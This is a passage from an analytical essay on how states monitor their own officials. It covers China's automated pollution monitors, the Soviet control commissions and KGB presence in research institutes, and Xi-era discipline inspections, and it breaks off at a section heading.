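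An automatic instrument also removes the company from the reporting chain. China automated its air-pollution monitors on different days in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses these dates to compare reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after each switch. There is no reason to expect weather or traffic to worsen on exactly the day a city automates its monitoring, so a sudden jump suggests that the earlier readings were wrong. Across 654 comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. If the new readings are accurate, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

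Some of the jump in readings after automation could come from better equipment, since a new instrument may read higher than an old one even if nobody had cheated. But online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, so people had evidently lacked information about the air. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that residents had previously bought too little protection. Honest readings therefore benefited residents as well as officials in the capital.

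Officials can still interfere with an automatic monitor. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air intakes of monitoring equipment with cotton, and a court jailed them the following year. More subtly, a city can clean the streets around its monitors or move a dirty factory to a district without monitors. Someone from outside has to choose the sites, guard the equipment and compare its readings with other evidence.

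Even an instrument fully protected from tampering measures only what its designers chose to measure. A gauge can record the pressure in a boiler every second, but its readings don't show whether the boiler's design is sound or whether its operators would know what to do in an emergency.

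## Soviet state control bodies, 1920 to 1990

Soviet leaders knew that managers lied in their reports, and they employed a great many people to check. The lying survived anyway. A speaker whom Harrison quotes at the head of his study complained that false reporting was a system that continued to operate "despite decades of monitoring". Much of the monitoring fell to special control bodies, which the leadership set up, merged, split and abolished about once a decade. (The Russian word *kontrol'* means checking more than command.)

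| Body | Reported to | Strongest sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Rabkrin, 1920–34 | Government | Disciplinary charges, referral to the courts |
| Central Control Commission, 1920–34 | Party congress | Expulsion from the party |
| Party Control Commission, 1934–52 | Central Committee | Expulsion, referral to the courts |
| Soviet (later State) Control, 1934–57 | Government | Dismissal, deductions from pay, referral to prosecutors |
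| Party-State Control Committee, 1962–65 | Central Committee and government | Dismissal, fines |
| People's Control Committee, 1965–90 | Government | Removal from post, fines |

### Lenin's plan

Rabkrin, the Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, began work in February 1920 with Stalin as its first head. Its founders hoped ordinary workers would go into government offices and learn to supervise the officials there.

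By early 1923 Lenin thought the inspectorate had failed. In "Better Fewer, But Better", the second of two pieces about it in *Lenin's Last Works*, he wrote that it had no authority and that no Soviet institution was worse organised. He wanted to cut its staff to three or four hundred carefully chosen people and join it to the party's Central Control Commission, which would gain 75 to 100 new members from among workers and peasants. Some of them would attend Politburo meetings and check the papers, and no one's authority, not even the General Secretary's, was to prevent this. When *Pravda* printed the proposal, it omitted the reference to the General Secretary, who by then was Stalin. Lenin expected critics to object that the new members would cause chaos by wandering aimlessly around the institutions.

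According to Shtemenko's *Milestones of the Activity of the North Caucasian Regional Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*, the party carried out the merger that April, with the control commission as the senior body. On paper, the commission was fairly independent. Under the party's rules of March 1921, in the Marxists Internet Archive's *On the Control Commissions* (1921), control commissions had to publish reports in the press and could take an unresolved dispute with a party committee to a congress or conference. But the commissions relied on the staff of the committees they were checking.

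Getty (1997) explains in *Pragmatists and Puritans* that nobody could sit on both a party committee and a control commission. But local party organisations elected the local commissions, so the committees in effect chose their own inspectors. In his 1987 history of Rabkrin, E. A. Rees called the local commissions "institutions running errands" for the committees. Lenin had wanted members of the central commission in Moscow to watch the General Secretary, but supporters of Stalin, who held that post, took over the commission early on. Its members helped him defeat his rivals by treating opposition as a breach of discipline and by adding their votes to his majority at thirteen joint meetings with the Central Committee in the 1920s.

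Under Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran Rabkrin from 1926 to 1930, inspections were used in arguments about industry. Inspectors accused managers and planners of hiding capacity and setting targets too low. Baron, in *Central Control Commission*, credits the joint agency with a major role in initiating economic policy in those years. Inspectors can usefully expose idle machines, but they will tend to overstate how many there are if their chief wants higher targets. Ordinary citizens took less part in the work than the agency's name suggested. Mitrokhin (2024), in *Formation of Soviet control bodies (1926–1934)*, finds that conflicts inside the party hindered efforts to involve them.

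In 1934 a party congress dissolved both bodies. Baron writes that Rabkrin was dissolved to strengthen the economic ministries. One of these was heavy industry, which Ordzhonikidze now headed.

### An inspector in Smolensk

Stalin told the same congress that provincial leaders hid the real situation from Moscow and behaved as though central decisions were meant for fools. His remedy was a new Party Control Commission with a representative in each region, appointed by Moscow and answerable only to it. These inspectors could attend any party meeting and, where officials were clearly violating a Central Committee decision, could give binding orders to state bodies and district party committees.

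In Smolensk, the inspector Leonid Paparde had to watch Ivan Rumiantsev, the regional party secretary. Moscow judged Rumiantsev by whether he got the flax harvest in and met his industrial targets, and until then had not been strict about his methods. It judged Paparde by how many investigations he opened and how many people he expelled.

Inspectors found many abuses. In one district near Stalingrad, the courts were confiscating convicts' property and selling it to friends, including the judges' wives. In Ukraine, a state farm director had sold 450 pigs without permission, and the district party committee, the local council and the prosecutor had all received pigs from the farm. Another state farm director told an inspector that he had orders to build but could get no materials until the supply office offered him nails and glass in exchange for meat, bread and money. Because the inspector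 had come to look for offenders, he regarded the supply officials as criminals. He could equally have concluded that nobody could carry out the building plan legally.

The inspectors could not attack a regional secretary openly, so they criticised his subordinates and reported on him to Moscow in secret. This worked for a while. During a check of party membership cards in 1935, the Central Committee publicly rebuked the leaders of Smolensk and Saratov for expelling members carelessly, and in the Saratov case it was certainly acting on an inspector's report. The Saratov secretary protested that the inspectors had become "a second center" of power in his region.

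Regional secretaries also had influence, and in March 1936 they got new rules that required inspectors to tell them regularly whom the inspectors planned to investigate. Nikolai Yezhov, who headed the commission and would soon run the secret police, told the inspectors to stop "thinking up new questions to put before the Central Committee". He also made them share the blame when a plan failed, which gave them a reason to hide failures.

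In June 1937 Stalin turned to the police. His envoy Lazar Kaganovich oversaw the arrest of Rumiantsev and most of his colleagues, and Paparde temporarily took over as second secretary. The police arrested Paparde in January 1938, and he was shot that August after a fifteen-minute trial. By 1939 a new set of regional secretaries had recovered most of the old powers, and the inspectors had to adapt their work to the secretaries' wishes. Getty sees the episode as evidence of Stalin's weakness, because he could not create a routine way of checking on his provincial leaders even though he could kill them.

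### Punish or assist

When an order failed, Stalin often could not tell whether the manager had neglected it or the order had been impossible. The economic historian Andrei Markevich analyses this problem in a paper whose title, *The Dictator's Dilemma*, also comes from Wintrobe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 orders are impossible and that managers neglect a fifth of the other 80. Then 36 orders fail, 20 because they were impossible and 16 because managers neglected them. A leader who sees only the failures and always blames the order would be right 56% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

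In the model, the manager knows whether an order is feasible and makes no effort if it isn't. A leader who badly wants the result both punishes the manager and sends more resources, because punishment can't make an impossible order feasible and resources won't make a lazy manager work. If the order matters less, the leader sometimes punishes the manager and sometimes sends help along with a threat.

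Markevich compared this model with the minutes of the Party Control Commission's bureau for six years between 1934 and 1951. Of 2,146 items, 507 concerned economic failures or offences. The bureau combined punishment with help in 18.2% of these cases, combined a threat with help in 34.9%, and punished without helping in 27.8%. Most of the rest were threats without help, which the model does not explain. Help might mean 200 tonnes of sulphur for a chemical plant, or an inspector who pressed its suppliers to deliver.

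The inspectors gave some help in more than half of the cases, which suggests that they often suspected the order was at fault. Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's deputies, said in 1939 that they should check whether directives were correct as well as whether officials had carried them out. But the commission had no authority to cancel an order, so it could get more cement for a badly conceived factory but could not stop the project.

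The Party Control Commission had a small central staff, which fell from 97 people in 1934 to between 15 and 20 during the war and was still only 41 in 1951. Between July 1940 and February 1941, its bureau received 789 reports from regional inspectors and took decisions on 83 of them. *The Records Management of the Party Control Commission, 1934–1952* describes a shortage of staff and a growing volume of paper. The commission admitted in 1952 that it had hardly ever managed to check local party organisations.

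The commission also treated officials differently according to rank. When a problem fell under Ordzhonikidze, the commission asked him to deal with it and did not threaten him. Cases that directly involved people at his level went to Stalin. In 1948 the commission investigated Polina Zhemchuzhina, the wife of the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and Stalin and the Politburo decided her fate on the basis of its report. Stalin held the real power in such a case, although Markevich treats this one as proof that the commission was still powerful.

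On the government side, a weaker Commission of Soviet Control replaced Rabkrin in 1934. It gained full ministry status in September 1940, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Rabkrin Established* (1923). In 1946 the ministry asked for the right to carry out criminal investigations and send cases straight to the courts, but Stalin refused.

Markevich, in *How Much Control is Enough?*, argues that Stalin wanted the most efficient system of control he could get, limited by how far he could trust the inspectors and by the risk of a "chaos of orders" from rival centres of power. The second limit recalls the objection Lenin had expected in 1923 and the Saratov secretary's complaint. It also helps to explain why Soviet leaders kept changing these bodies. Officials can ignore an inspector who has no power to give orders, but an inspector with that power becomes a second manager, and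 whoever runs the inspectorate can use it against colleagues.

Molotov became minister of state control in November 1956. In June 1957 he joined an unsuccessful attempt to remove Khrushchev and lost the post. In August the government replaced the ministry with a commission.

### Shelepin's committee

Khrushchev went back to Lenin's design in November 1962 and combined party and state control in a single Party-State Control Committee. Its chairman was Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, who was also a secretary of the Central Committee and a deputy prime minister. The committee could investigate, punish and dismiss people in any branch of the economy or administration. Jan Adams points out in *Institutional Change in the 1970s* that a chairman with these powers could remove opponents and build up a following of his own.

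Shelepin took part in the plot that removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and a month later he joined the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. His new colleagues now had the most to fear from the committee. In December 1965 they ended the party's role in it, renamed it the People's Control Committee, and made Pavel Kovanov, who had little personal authority, its chairman. The stronger body had lasted three years. According to Adams, they weakened it mainly because of what Shelepin might do with it, not because of how well its inspectors did their jobs.

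### Nine and a half million volunteers

The new committee kept and expanded the old one's network of volunteers, who inspected their own workplaces in their spare time. Their number rose from fewer than 2 million in March 1963 to about 5 million when the new committee took over. By January 1976 there were 9.5 million, in nearly 1.3 million groups and posts. The committee's officials said another 20 million people a year joined one-off mass inspections or gave technical advice.

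The volunteers were not especially independent of the party. By the end of 1976, 4 million of them were party members and another million belonged to its youth league. More than 90% of the group chairmen sat on a party bureau or committee, or were deputy secretaries of their party organisation. A worker reporting that his factory was faking its output would therefore usually have gone to someone from the factory's party leadership, which also wanted the plan fulfilled.

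The control bodies mostly found waste, theft, poor goods and idle labour. A factory in Saratov was making bad refrigerators because its supplier sent defective thermostats. The factory's volunteer inspectors got the supplier to promise better ones, and volunteers at the supplier were to check that it kept the promise. At Elektrosila, a Leningrad maker of generators, an engineer who volunteered as an inspector learned that a large axle would be late and invented a test that saved half a year. In 1971 the Leningrad committee fined a plant 78,000 roubles for an inflated report. Professional inspectors in Moscow also checked ministries for surplus staff and ordered ministers to make cuts, with mixed results.

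Adams took these stories from the Soviet press and from interviews with officials, who naturally described their successes. The party leadership was less satisfied. Brezhnev complained in December 1969 that the inspectors had failed to prevent economic losses, and in 1975 the Central Committee criticised the Latvian branch for recording faults mechanically without analysing their causes. A Soviet jurist, N. G. Kuznetsova, estimated that same year that the shortages, waste and theft the volunteers dealt with every day made up no more than 1% of the economy's losses. She attributed the rest to officials who did their jobs badly, chiefly through defective output, late deliveries and delayed freight wagons. (Her breakdown adds up to only 90%, so the figures are rough.)

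Adams thought the committee was acquiring a political role. Its officials told her that the government sent them all draft laws for comment, and they had gathered information for new conservation measures. Every year they also looked for unused labour and materials that planners could include in the next plan. This influence mostly served to make existing policy work better. A party journal defined the inspectors' main task as checking that people carried out party and government directives, and Adams gave no example of inspectors telling the leadership that a directive was wrong. None of the committee's eleven specialised departments dealt with industrial safety, which was mainly the responsibility of separate technical inspectorates.

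The People's Control Committee lasted 25 years, longer than any of its predecessors, perhaps because no leader had much reason to fear it. By the time it ended in 1990, newspapers and a partly elected parliament were exposing officials' failures in public.

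## China's discipline inspection commissions and central inspection tours

The Chinese Communist Party modelled its discipline commissions on the Soviet control commissions, and for decades they had the same weakness in the provinces. A local party committee largely controlled the careers of the people who were supposed to inspect it. Since 2013 Xi Jinping has tried to fix this by making local inspectors answer more to the level above them and by sending many more inspection teams from Beijing. Chinese officials have much more to fear from these inspectors than Soviet managers had from the volunteers of People's Control.

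### Commissions, resident offices and detention

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), led by Politburo Standing Committee member Li Xi, sits above commissions in the provinces, cities and counties. The commissions enforce party discipline, which forbids disloyalty and "improper discussion" of central policy as well as bribery.

Party discipline applies only to party members, so in March 2018 China created the National Supervisory Commission, which has power over everyone who exercises public authority, including judges, managers of state firms and administrators of public universities. It shares its offices and most of its staff with the CCDI, so the same investigators can punish a manager under party rules and prepare a bribery case against him for the prosecutors.

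Investigators can also detain an official while they investigate him. This form of detention, *liuzhi*, replaced an older party practice that had no proper basis in law. The detainee has no right to a lawyer. The 2018 law allowed three months of detention with one three-month extension, and amendments that took effect in June 2025 allow another two months in serious cases. Isolation and pressure can lead detainees to reveal who paid whom, though some of the confessions may be false. They are a poor way to find out whether a design is safe, because a detained engineer has a strong reason to agree with whatever his questioners suspect.

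The CCDI also keeps resident offices inside central ministries and large state firms. A resident inspector in a ministry can attend meetings of its party leadership and read the papers. If the head of procurement awards a contract to his cousin, the inspector can report it to the CCDI without the minister's approval. Resident inspectors used to be less useful, partly because many heads of the resident offices also ran ordinary ministry business and so shared responsibility for what they inspected. In 2014 the CCDI told them to give up those duties.

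Local inspectors had a similar problem. A city's commission usually needed the city party secretary's approval to investigate an important official. In November 2013 the Central Committee decided that local commissions must report leads and cases to the commission above them and their own party committee at the same time. The decision also gave the higher commission the main role in nominating the local commissions' chiefs.

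The Central Committee returned to the subject in October 2026, in a long decision on party discipline. According to HK01's *解讀五中全會｜《決議》九大看點 紀監委權力加大強化* (2026), the next higher commission is to take the lead in supervision and corruption cases. Local commissions and resident offices must report to it at least every six months on how the leaders they watch, especially the top one, use their power. This should make it harder for a city secretary to put a subject off limits to his own inspectors. It does not affect subjects that Beijing has put off limits, and local commissions still also answer to the local party committee.

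Two other parts of the decision bear on the yes-man problem. The top official at a meeting must give his opinion last, and nobody may suppress or retaliate against comrades who disagree. Speaking last gives subordinates one less hint about what advice he wants, though they will often have others. HK01 also describes new rules on members' behaviour online, which it explains partly by the ban on improper discussion, so members still have to guess which disagreements the party welcomes.

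Inspectors are also open to bribes and favours. In the first half of 2026 the discipline system opened cases against 1,685 of its own staff and sent 138 people to prosecutors, according to the CCDI's *中央纪委国家监委通报2026年上半年对纪检监察干部监督检查审查调查情况* (2026). Such cases give some protection against the deals between inspector and inspected that Tirole described, but the people who police the inspectors work for the same organisation, and its leaders decide what to publish.

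### Following a tour from start to finish

Commissions and resident offices stay in one place, while central inspection tours (*xunshi*) send a temporary team to an organisation for a few weeks or months. The party tries to visit every province, central ministry, top state firm and top university once in each five-year term.

A leading group under Li Xi plans the rounds and the Central Committee approves them. Some rounds cover a single sector. Central inspectors visited 42 large state companies in 2019, 31 universities in the first half of 2021 and 25 banks, insurers, exchanges and regulators later that year, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中共中央第八轮巡视针对25家金融单位*. Inspecting similar organisations together lets inspectors compare them, but an organisation that expects an inspection has time to tidy its files.

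The seventh round of central inspections since the 2022 party congress began with a meeting on 8 April 2026, described in Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses high-quality disciplinary inspection for sound five-year plan launch* (2026). Fifteen teams covered 36 organisations, two or three each. The party appoints team heads for one tour at a time to make it harder for them to build lasting ties with the people they inspect.

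The teams moved in from mid-April. On arrival, a team meets the organisation's leaders and publishes a telephone number and a postal address for complaints. It usually invites complaints about the leaders and their senior subordinates, mainly over breaches of party discipline. Other complaints go to the organisation itself or to the department responsible. If a technician writes about a dangerous laboratory without accusing anyone of corruption, the laboratory's own managers may therefore handle her letter.

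The inspectors then interview leaders and staff one by one, read minutes and accounts, check personnel files and visit lower offices. They look for leads but leave disciplinary investigations to the commissions. In the procurement case, the team might learn of the cousin from a letter, find the contract in the accounts and pass both to the CCDI.

This round lasted two and a half months, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方新一轮巡视教育部及全国31所大学*, so the teams would have finished around the end of June. Their detailed reports are confidential. The Politburo discussed a summary on 23 October, and news of the feedback came two days later, six months after the teams arrived. That may be quick enough for dealing with a corrupt official, who will probably still be there, but it is very slow for a fault that could cause an accident next week. Inspectors can report urgent news to their superiors earlier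 if they recognise that it is urgent.

The leaders of all 36 organisations heard the findings at a joint meeting, and each organisation then met separately with its inspection team. Lianhe Zaobao's *中共第七轮巡视完成反馈 部分领导干部问题线索移交处理* notes that the official report did not give the specific problems or the number of officials whose names the teams had passed on. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the inspectors missed something.

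The organisation then carries out "rectification", in which it lists the problems, corrects them and reports back. Its party chief is personally responsible, and the party threatens to punish anyone who fakes the corrections. But the chief still supplies much of the evidence that the corrections are real, so he has some of the same incentives as a Soviet director reporting on his own plan.

Inspectors sometimes return to places they have already inspected. In the summer of 2016 a team went back to Tianjin, first inspected in 2014, and that September the CCDI announced an investigation of Huang Xingguo, the city's mayor and acting party secretary. Either the first team had missed what he was doing or the leadership had not been ready to act on it.

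### A million cases a year

The number of investigations has grown enormously. The figures below come from HK01's *解讀五中全會｜數據看反腐* (2026), which draws on the CCDI's published reports.

| Period | Cases opened | People punished |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002 – June 2007 | 678,000 | 518,000 |
| November 2007 – June 2012 | 644,000 | 668,000 |
| 2012–2017 congress term | 1,545,000 | 1,537,000 |
| 2017–2022 congress term | 3,066,000 | 2,992,000 |
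| 2023 | 626,000 | 610,000 |
| 2024 | 877,000 | 889,000 |
| 2025 | 1,012,000 | 983,000 |
| January – September 2026 | 800,000 | 680,000 |

In 2025 the commissions opened about seven times as many cases as in an average year between 2007 and 2012. Most of the people they punish are minor figures. Of the 680,000 people punished in the first nine months of 2026, 467,000 were villagers, company employees and others outside the official ranks, according to UDN's *陸官場大清洗 前三季68萬人受處分、省部級及以上官員105人* (2026). Only 105 held provincial or ministerial rank or higher, up from 41 in the same months of 2025.

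These totals depend on how much corruption there is, how hard inspectors look for it, and what they count as an offence. A commission that needs to look busy, as Stalin's regional inspectors did, can also raise its total by finding many small cases in villages.

The same commissions received 3.5 million letters, calls and visits in the first nine months of 2026, including 847,000 accusations. People evidently still think complaining is worthwhile, though most of what they can report is how officials have treated them or what officials own.

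### What inspections change

Better evidence comes from studies that measure something other than the number of cases. The economists Ting Chen and James Kung examined more than a million land sales by local governments between 2004 and 2016. Firms with links to Politburo members had been paying 55 to 60% less than other buyers. Chen and Kung also matched plots within 500 metres of each other to avoid comparing a city centre with a distant suburb. They found that the discount shrank by roughly a third to two-fifths in provinces that central inspectors had visited or where Xi had installed a new party secretary.

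A well-connected buyer who had once paid about 43 million yuan for a plot worth 100 million would now pay something over 60 million. The change was real and affected families close to the top, but a large discount remained. The timing also leaves some doubt about what caused the change, because Xi did not choose at random which provinces to inspect first or which provincial secretaries to replace.

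Inspections can also make officials reluctant to act. In *Frightened Mandarins* (2022), the political scientist Erik Wang compared localities that anti-corruption investigations reached at different times and found that officials proposed less land for development after investigators arrived. Officials may have wanted some of the missing projects only for the bribes, so the decline was not entirely bad. But honest officials also take a risk when they approve a project, because something may later look wrong, and they can avoid that risk by not acting.

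The same fear could affect warnings, although Wang did not study them. An official who writes down a hazard creates a record that he knew about it, which he may not want if he cannot fix the hazard himself.

Pollution is a more direct test of enforcement. China has run separate central environmental inspections since 2015. In May 2026 seven teams began month-long visits to seven provinces and regions and to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, with hotlines and postal boxes for pollution complaints, according to Xinhua's *China launches new batch of environmental inspections* (2026). In a 2023 study of earlier visits, Valerie Karplus and Mengying Wu found that sulphur dioxide pollution from coal power plants fell while inspectors were there and rose again after they left.

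So the managers were able to run their plants more cleanly, but they had no reason to do so for the rest of the year. A temporary team may do better with a fault that needs a single repair, such as a missing filter, than with one that needs daily care.

There is much less evidence that inspections make reported data more accurate. Liaoning's governor admitted the province's fraud only years after inspectors had warned about it. Inspectors can discover that officials are lying, but the officials can start again once the inspectors leave, unless someone also changes who does the measuring, as China did with its pollution monitors.

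### A factional weapon or real enforcement

Xi presents the campaign as a fight against the greatest threat to the party, while some analysts suspect that he also uses it to remove particular people, as Infobae's *Purga en China* (2026) notes. Some statistical evidence supports this suspicion. Jiangnan Zhu and Dong Zhang found in 2017 that competition between new provincial leaders and their predecessors' networks could raise investigations of senior officials by up to 20%. Yuen Yuen Ang, who followed the party secretaries of 331 cities for her book *China's Gilded Age* (2020), found that an official was more likely to fall if his patron had fallen, and that good economic results did not protect him.

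Ang's result fits a factional purge, but an honest investigation would also produce it. A corrupt patron tends to promote people who share his profits, and when investigators detain him, he has good reason to name them. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how corrupt the uninvestigated officials were.

In a 2018 paper, Lorentzen, whose model of press censorship came up earlier, and Xi Lu instead examined whether personal ties to members of the Politburo Standing Committee protected officials. Ties to Xi Jinping appeared to exempt them, while ties to the other six members gave no special protection. Even so, Lorentzen and Lu concluded that the campaign was mainly a sincere attempt to stop corruption from undermining promotion on merit. The political scientist Melanie Manion has also argued for taking the campaign seriously, partly because Xi changed institutions as well as arresting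 people. He would hardly have needed to reorganise inspection in every county just to remove a few rivals.

Ties to Xi have seemed to offer less protection since then. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who runs the army's anti-corruption campaign, remain of the seven people who sat on the Central Military Commission at the end of 2022. Several of the others had risen under Xi, and some of these purges concerned military equipment. Zhang Youxia, the commission's former vice-chairman, and another general, Liu Zhenli, are accused of serious disloyalty and factional activity, according to UDN's *中共五中全會聚焦21大人事 第七代幹部領導層扮要角*, which relays reporting by the *South China Morning Post*.

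The two views are easier to reconcile if corruption is very common. Suppose 1,000 senior officials have taken bribes and the CCDI can investigate 100 of them. It could choose only people the leader distrusts and still have a genuine case against every one. The campaign would then both reduce bribery and serve his political interests. This seems the most likely interpretation, though the files that would show how the CCDI chooses its targets are closed.

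The double purpose of inspections makes them less useful to a leader who wants information. An official who is honest about money but has lost his patron cannot be sure what a visiting team is looking for, so he has reason to tell it as little as possible. The inspectors also know which findings could look like an attack on Xi.

### What inspectors look for

At the launch of the eighth round in October 2026, Li Xi told the teams that their fundamental task was the "two upholds", which means upholding Xi's position as the core of the party and the authority of the central leadership. An inspector with those instructions can report that a ministry has carried out Xi's policy badly, but would have to be very brave to report that the ministry had carried it out well and that the policy itself was dangerous.

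The eighth round covers the Ministry of Education and 31 universities, including Tsinghua, Peking University, Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which do much of China's advanced research. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Li asked the teams to examine moral education, the joint development of education, science and talent, the prevention of risks, and the state of the party organisation. Times Higher Education reported that inspectors found weak "ideological work" in all the universities they visited in 2021. They told Tsinghua that it also lacked "risk prevention". That phrase could include laboratory safety, but it probably did not in a report about students' political education.

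Many of the 36 organisations in the seventh round do scientific work or regulate hazards. UDN's *五中全會前 中共政治局開會審議巡視報告* lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main science foundation and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs nuclear weapons. It also lists the ministry for emergencies and the agencies responsible for mine safety, medicines and disease control. The ministries for science and for industry were not on the list. Neither 2026 round concentrated on state firms, although Kurir's *KPK poziva na jačanje borbe protiv korupcije tokom perioda 15. petogodišnjeg plana* lists them, with energy and higher education, among the main targets of the CCDI's anti-corruption work in 2025.

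Technical danger is therefore partly within the inspectors' mandate. After the seventh round, the Politburo told the organisations to do more to find "risks and hidden dangers" and control them at source. In 2021 Li's predecessor, Zhao Leji, asked the teams at the banks to look for any failure to prevent a systemic financial crisis. Once the leadership has named a danger, inspectors can check whether an organisation is dealing with it.

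Inspection teams will mostly ask about the organisation rather than the danger it oversees. At the mine safety agency, a team would want to know whether the leaders took bribes from mine owners and whether they followed up on central orders. Both matter a great deal to miners, but the team would not normally test roof supports or check ventilation calculations. Technical regulators do that work, and the State Council also sends out its own work-safety inspections. Discipline investigators tend to come in after a major accident to decide which officials to punish.

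The inspection teams rely mainly on people from discipline, personnel and audit work, and borrow others from various organisations for a single tour. They can call in specialists, but someone first has to suspect a technical problem. In a narrow field, the specialists may well work for the institute under inspection or hope for its funding.

Suppose an inspection team spends ten weeks at a physics institute where the purchasing is honest, the director is loyal and the party committee keeps thorough minutes. One group's experiment has a serious design fault. Two junior researchers suspect it but have told only each other. The inspectors could do their job perfectly and give the institute a good report without ever looking at the experiment. A leader in Beijing who read the report might then feel reassured about the experiment too.

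## Secrecy departments and state security officers in Soviet research institutes

From the late 1940s, Soviet research institutes had a secrecy office that looked after classified papers and vetted staff. At the more important institutes, a state security officer also ran informers among the scientists. Unlike Chinese inspection teams, which leave after a couple of months, these people were there all year. Some of them could follow the science, and the officer reported to his own service rather than to the ministry that ran the institute. In theory, they had a better chance than any other internal channel of catching a dangerous experiment early.

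### The first department

*The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes the 47-page manual of March 1948 that set the basic rules. Every institute and enterprise had to have a secret department, which was renamed the first department in 1965. The department kept secret papers behind strong doors and barred windows and logged the papers' movements. A separate pool of typists handled secret texts and had to hand in even spoiled sheets at the end of the day. Researchers made their notes in bound notebooks with numbered pages, which they collected from the department in the morning and returned at night.

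Suppose an engineer wants to know why a pump like hers failed at another institute. To read the failure report, she needs clearance and a reason her superiors will accept. She also has to know the report exists, which is probably the hardest part, because the people who could tell her have signed a pledge not to.

Before a researcher could publish her results, a commission at her institute had to certify that the article gave away no secrets, and a censor then had to approve it. The censors' lists of forbidden topics were also secret. Siddiqi points out that people who could not see a list tended to assume that it covered more than it did. To attend a conference abroad, the researcher needed approval from a party travel commission, to which the KGB gave its opinion of her.

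The secrecy department, or first department, cared more about keeping track of documents than about what they contained. In September 1954 an engineer at NII-88, a rocket institute outside Moscow, found that two copies of a report on testing a missile guidance system were missing from his briefcase. He waited a week before telling the first department, which waited another five days before telling the KGB. A commission then established that the report, though stamped secret, contained nothing secret. The search continued anyway and spread to at least three other institutes that autumn, but nobody found the copies.

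The first department existed to report this kind of lapse, but it hesitated when the lapse might reflect badly on its own work. It would presumably have been no quicker to report an accident.

### Clearances

Staff who handled secrets needed a clearance. The personnel department sent an applicant's life history and list of relatives to the first department, which passed them to the KGB. If the KGB refused, nobody was allowed to tell the applicant, and the manager had to invent another reason for turning him down. *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020) cites a KGB newsletter's figure of up to 2.5 million checks a year by the mid-1980s. At one Vilnius institute that designed radio-measurement devices, 45% of the 1,997 employees had clearances in 1987.

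Refusals were not very common. In Lithuania the KGB issued 4,257 clearances in 1973 and rejected about 7% of applicants, according to Harrison and Zaksauskienė's *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (2013). But people could not know what was in their files, and some avoided promotion so that nobody would look. Managers had reason to prefer a candidate of known loyalty to a more talented one who might cause trouble with the KGB. Harrison and Zaksauskienė think that an economy based on standardised mass production could tolerate this. A laboratory working on something new probably could not tolerate it as easily.

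The 1965 rules also barred anyone whom the management or the party organisation described unfavourably. Lezina gives no example of a director using this rule against an engineer who had warned of a technical danger, but an engineer thinking of going over the director's head would have had to consider the possibility.

Directors also had some room to resist the KGB. The head of the Elfa electrical factory in Lithuania repeatedly put off KGB requests to move politically unreliable employees by waiting for each KGB supervisor to be replaced. In one case, the delay lasted almost twenty years. Harrison and Zaksauskienė conclude that failing to meet the plan harmed a director more than failing on security. They also found no sign that any officer took bribes, which makes this channel unusual among those described so far.

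### The officer and his informers

Most of the first department's staff were not KGB officers, although many employees assumed that the department was part of the KGB. The staff worked under the institute's director and his deputy for the secrecy "regime", who was usually a KGB officer under civilian cover. Such deputies first appeared at nuclear sites in 1947, and by 1963 all defence plants were supposed to have one. An operational officer from the local KGB was also responsible for the site. From 1962 this officer ran the informers there and approved clearances, so a scientist whose promotion depended on him had a reason to cooperate.

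In 1966 the Lithuanian KGB had 26 officers covering the republic's important factories and research institutes, as well as its railways and airports. By 1968 they were responsible for 107 facilities, 34 of them in research or electronics, and had 239 informers. The typical informer was an engineer with a degree and five to fifteen years' experience of informing. An engineer like this would be far more likely than a visiting auditor to recognise a bad design.

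He would also know what his officer wanted to hear. In October 1985 the head of the Vilnius city KGB said that 85% of the signals his industrial group had checked concerned "ideological sabotage". His examples included nationalist remarks, contacts with the church, underground videotapes and an excessive liking for Western records. The figure comes from a single speech, and the chief may have stressed ideology because his superiors did. Lezina also leaves aside the KGB's separate task of preventing accidents. But if a security service treats jokes and Western records as threats, it will probably receive more reports about them than about technical faults such as a broken pump.

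### Beria's plenipotentiaries

The atomic project had a much more powerful version of this system. In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, in charge of the committee building a Soviet bomb. Beria placed plenipotentiaries, several of them state security generals, in the main laboratories and plants. They formally represented the government, so no director or minister could give them orders, and they wrote directly to Beria.

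General Ivan Tkachenko, a state security officer, watched the plutonium plant in the Urals. In the summer of 1948, soon after its first reactor started up, he told Beria that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, was ignoring safety rules and walking into areas where radiation was well above the permitted level. The plant's managers were unlikely to report this about Kurchatov themselves. Tkachenko could report it without knowing physics, because he only had to compare an instrument reading with the permitted limit.

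His report seems to have changed little. By early 1949 the reactor's aluminium tubes were corroding and it had to stop for repairs. There was not enough uranium for a second load, so workers took out the radioactive slugs and sorted them for reuse. Kurchatov joined in the sorting, and many of the workers received heavy doses. The people in charge knew this was dangerous but were in a hurry to get the plutonium.

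Non-scientists found it harder to judge whether something would work. The physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov recalled that a group of officials and generals once asked him how he knew that a piece of metal was plutonium and not iron. He told them to touch it, because plutonium is warm, but they still had to take his word that the warmth meant it was plutonium. Beria got around this problem partly by having other scientists repeat important calculations and by comparing the results with what his spies had obtained from the American project.

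So Beria did know more than an ordinary minister would have, but he had special reasons to want accurate answers and special means of getting them. Stalin would learn on the day of the test whether the bomb worked. (The same need for a bomb helped to shield Soviet physics from ideological attack.) There was no such test for the harm done along the way. From 1949 the plutonium plant released radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that villagers downstream drank from. A plenipotentiary who reported this to Beria would have been reporting harm that the project's leaders were prepared to accept.

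### What the KGB looked for after an accident

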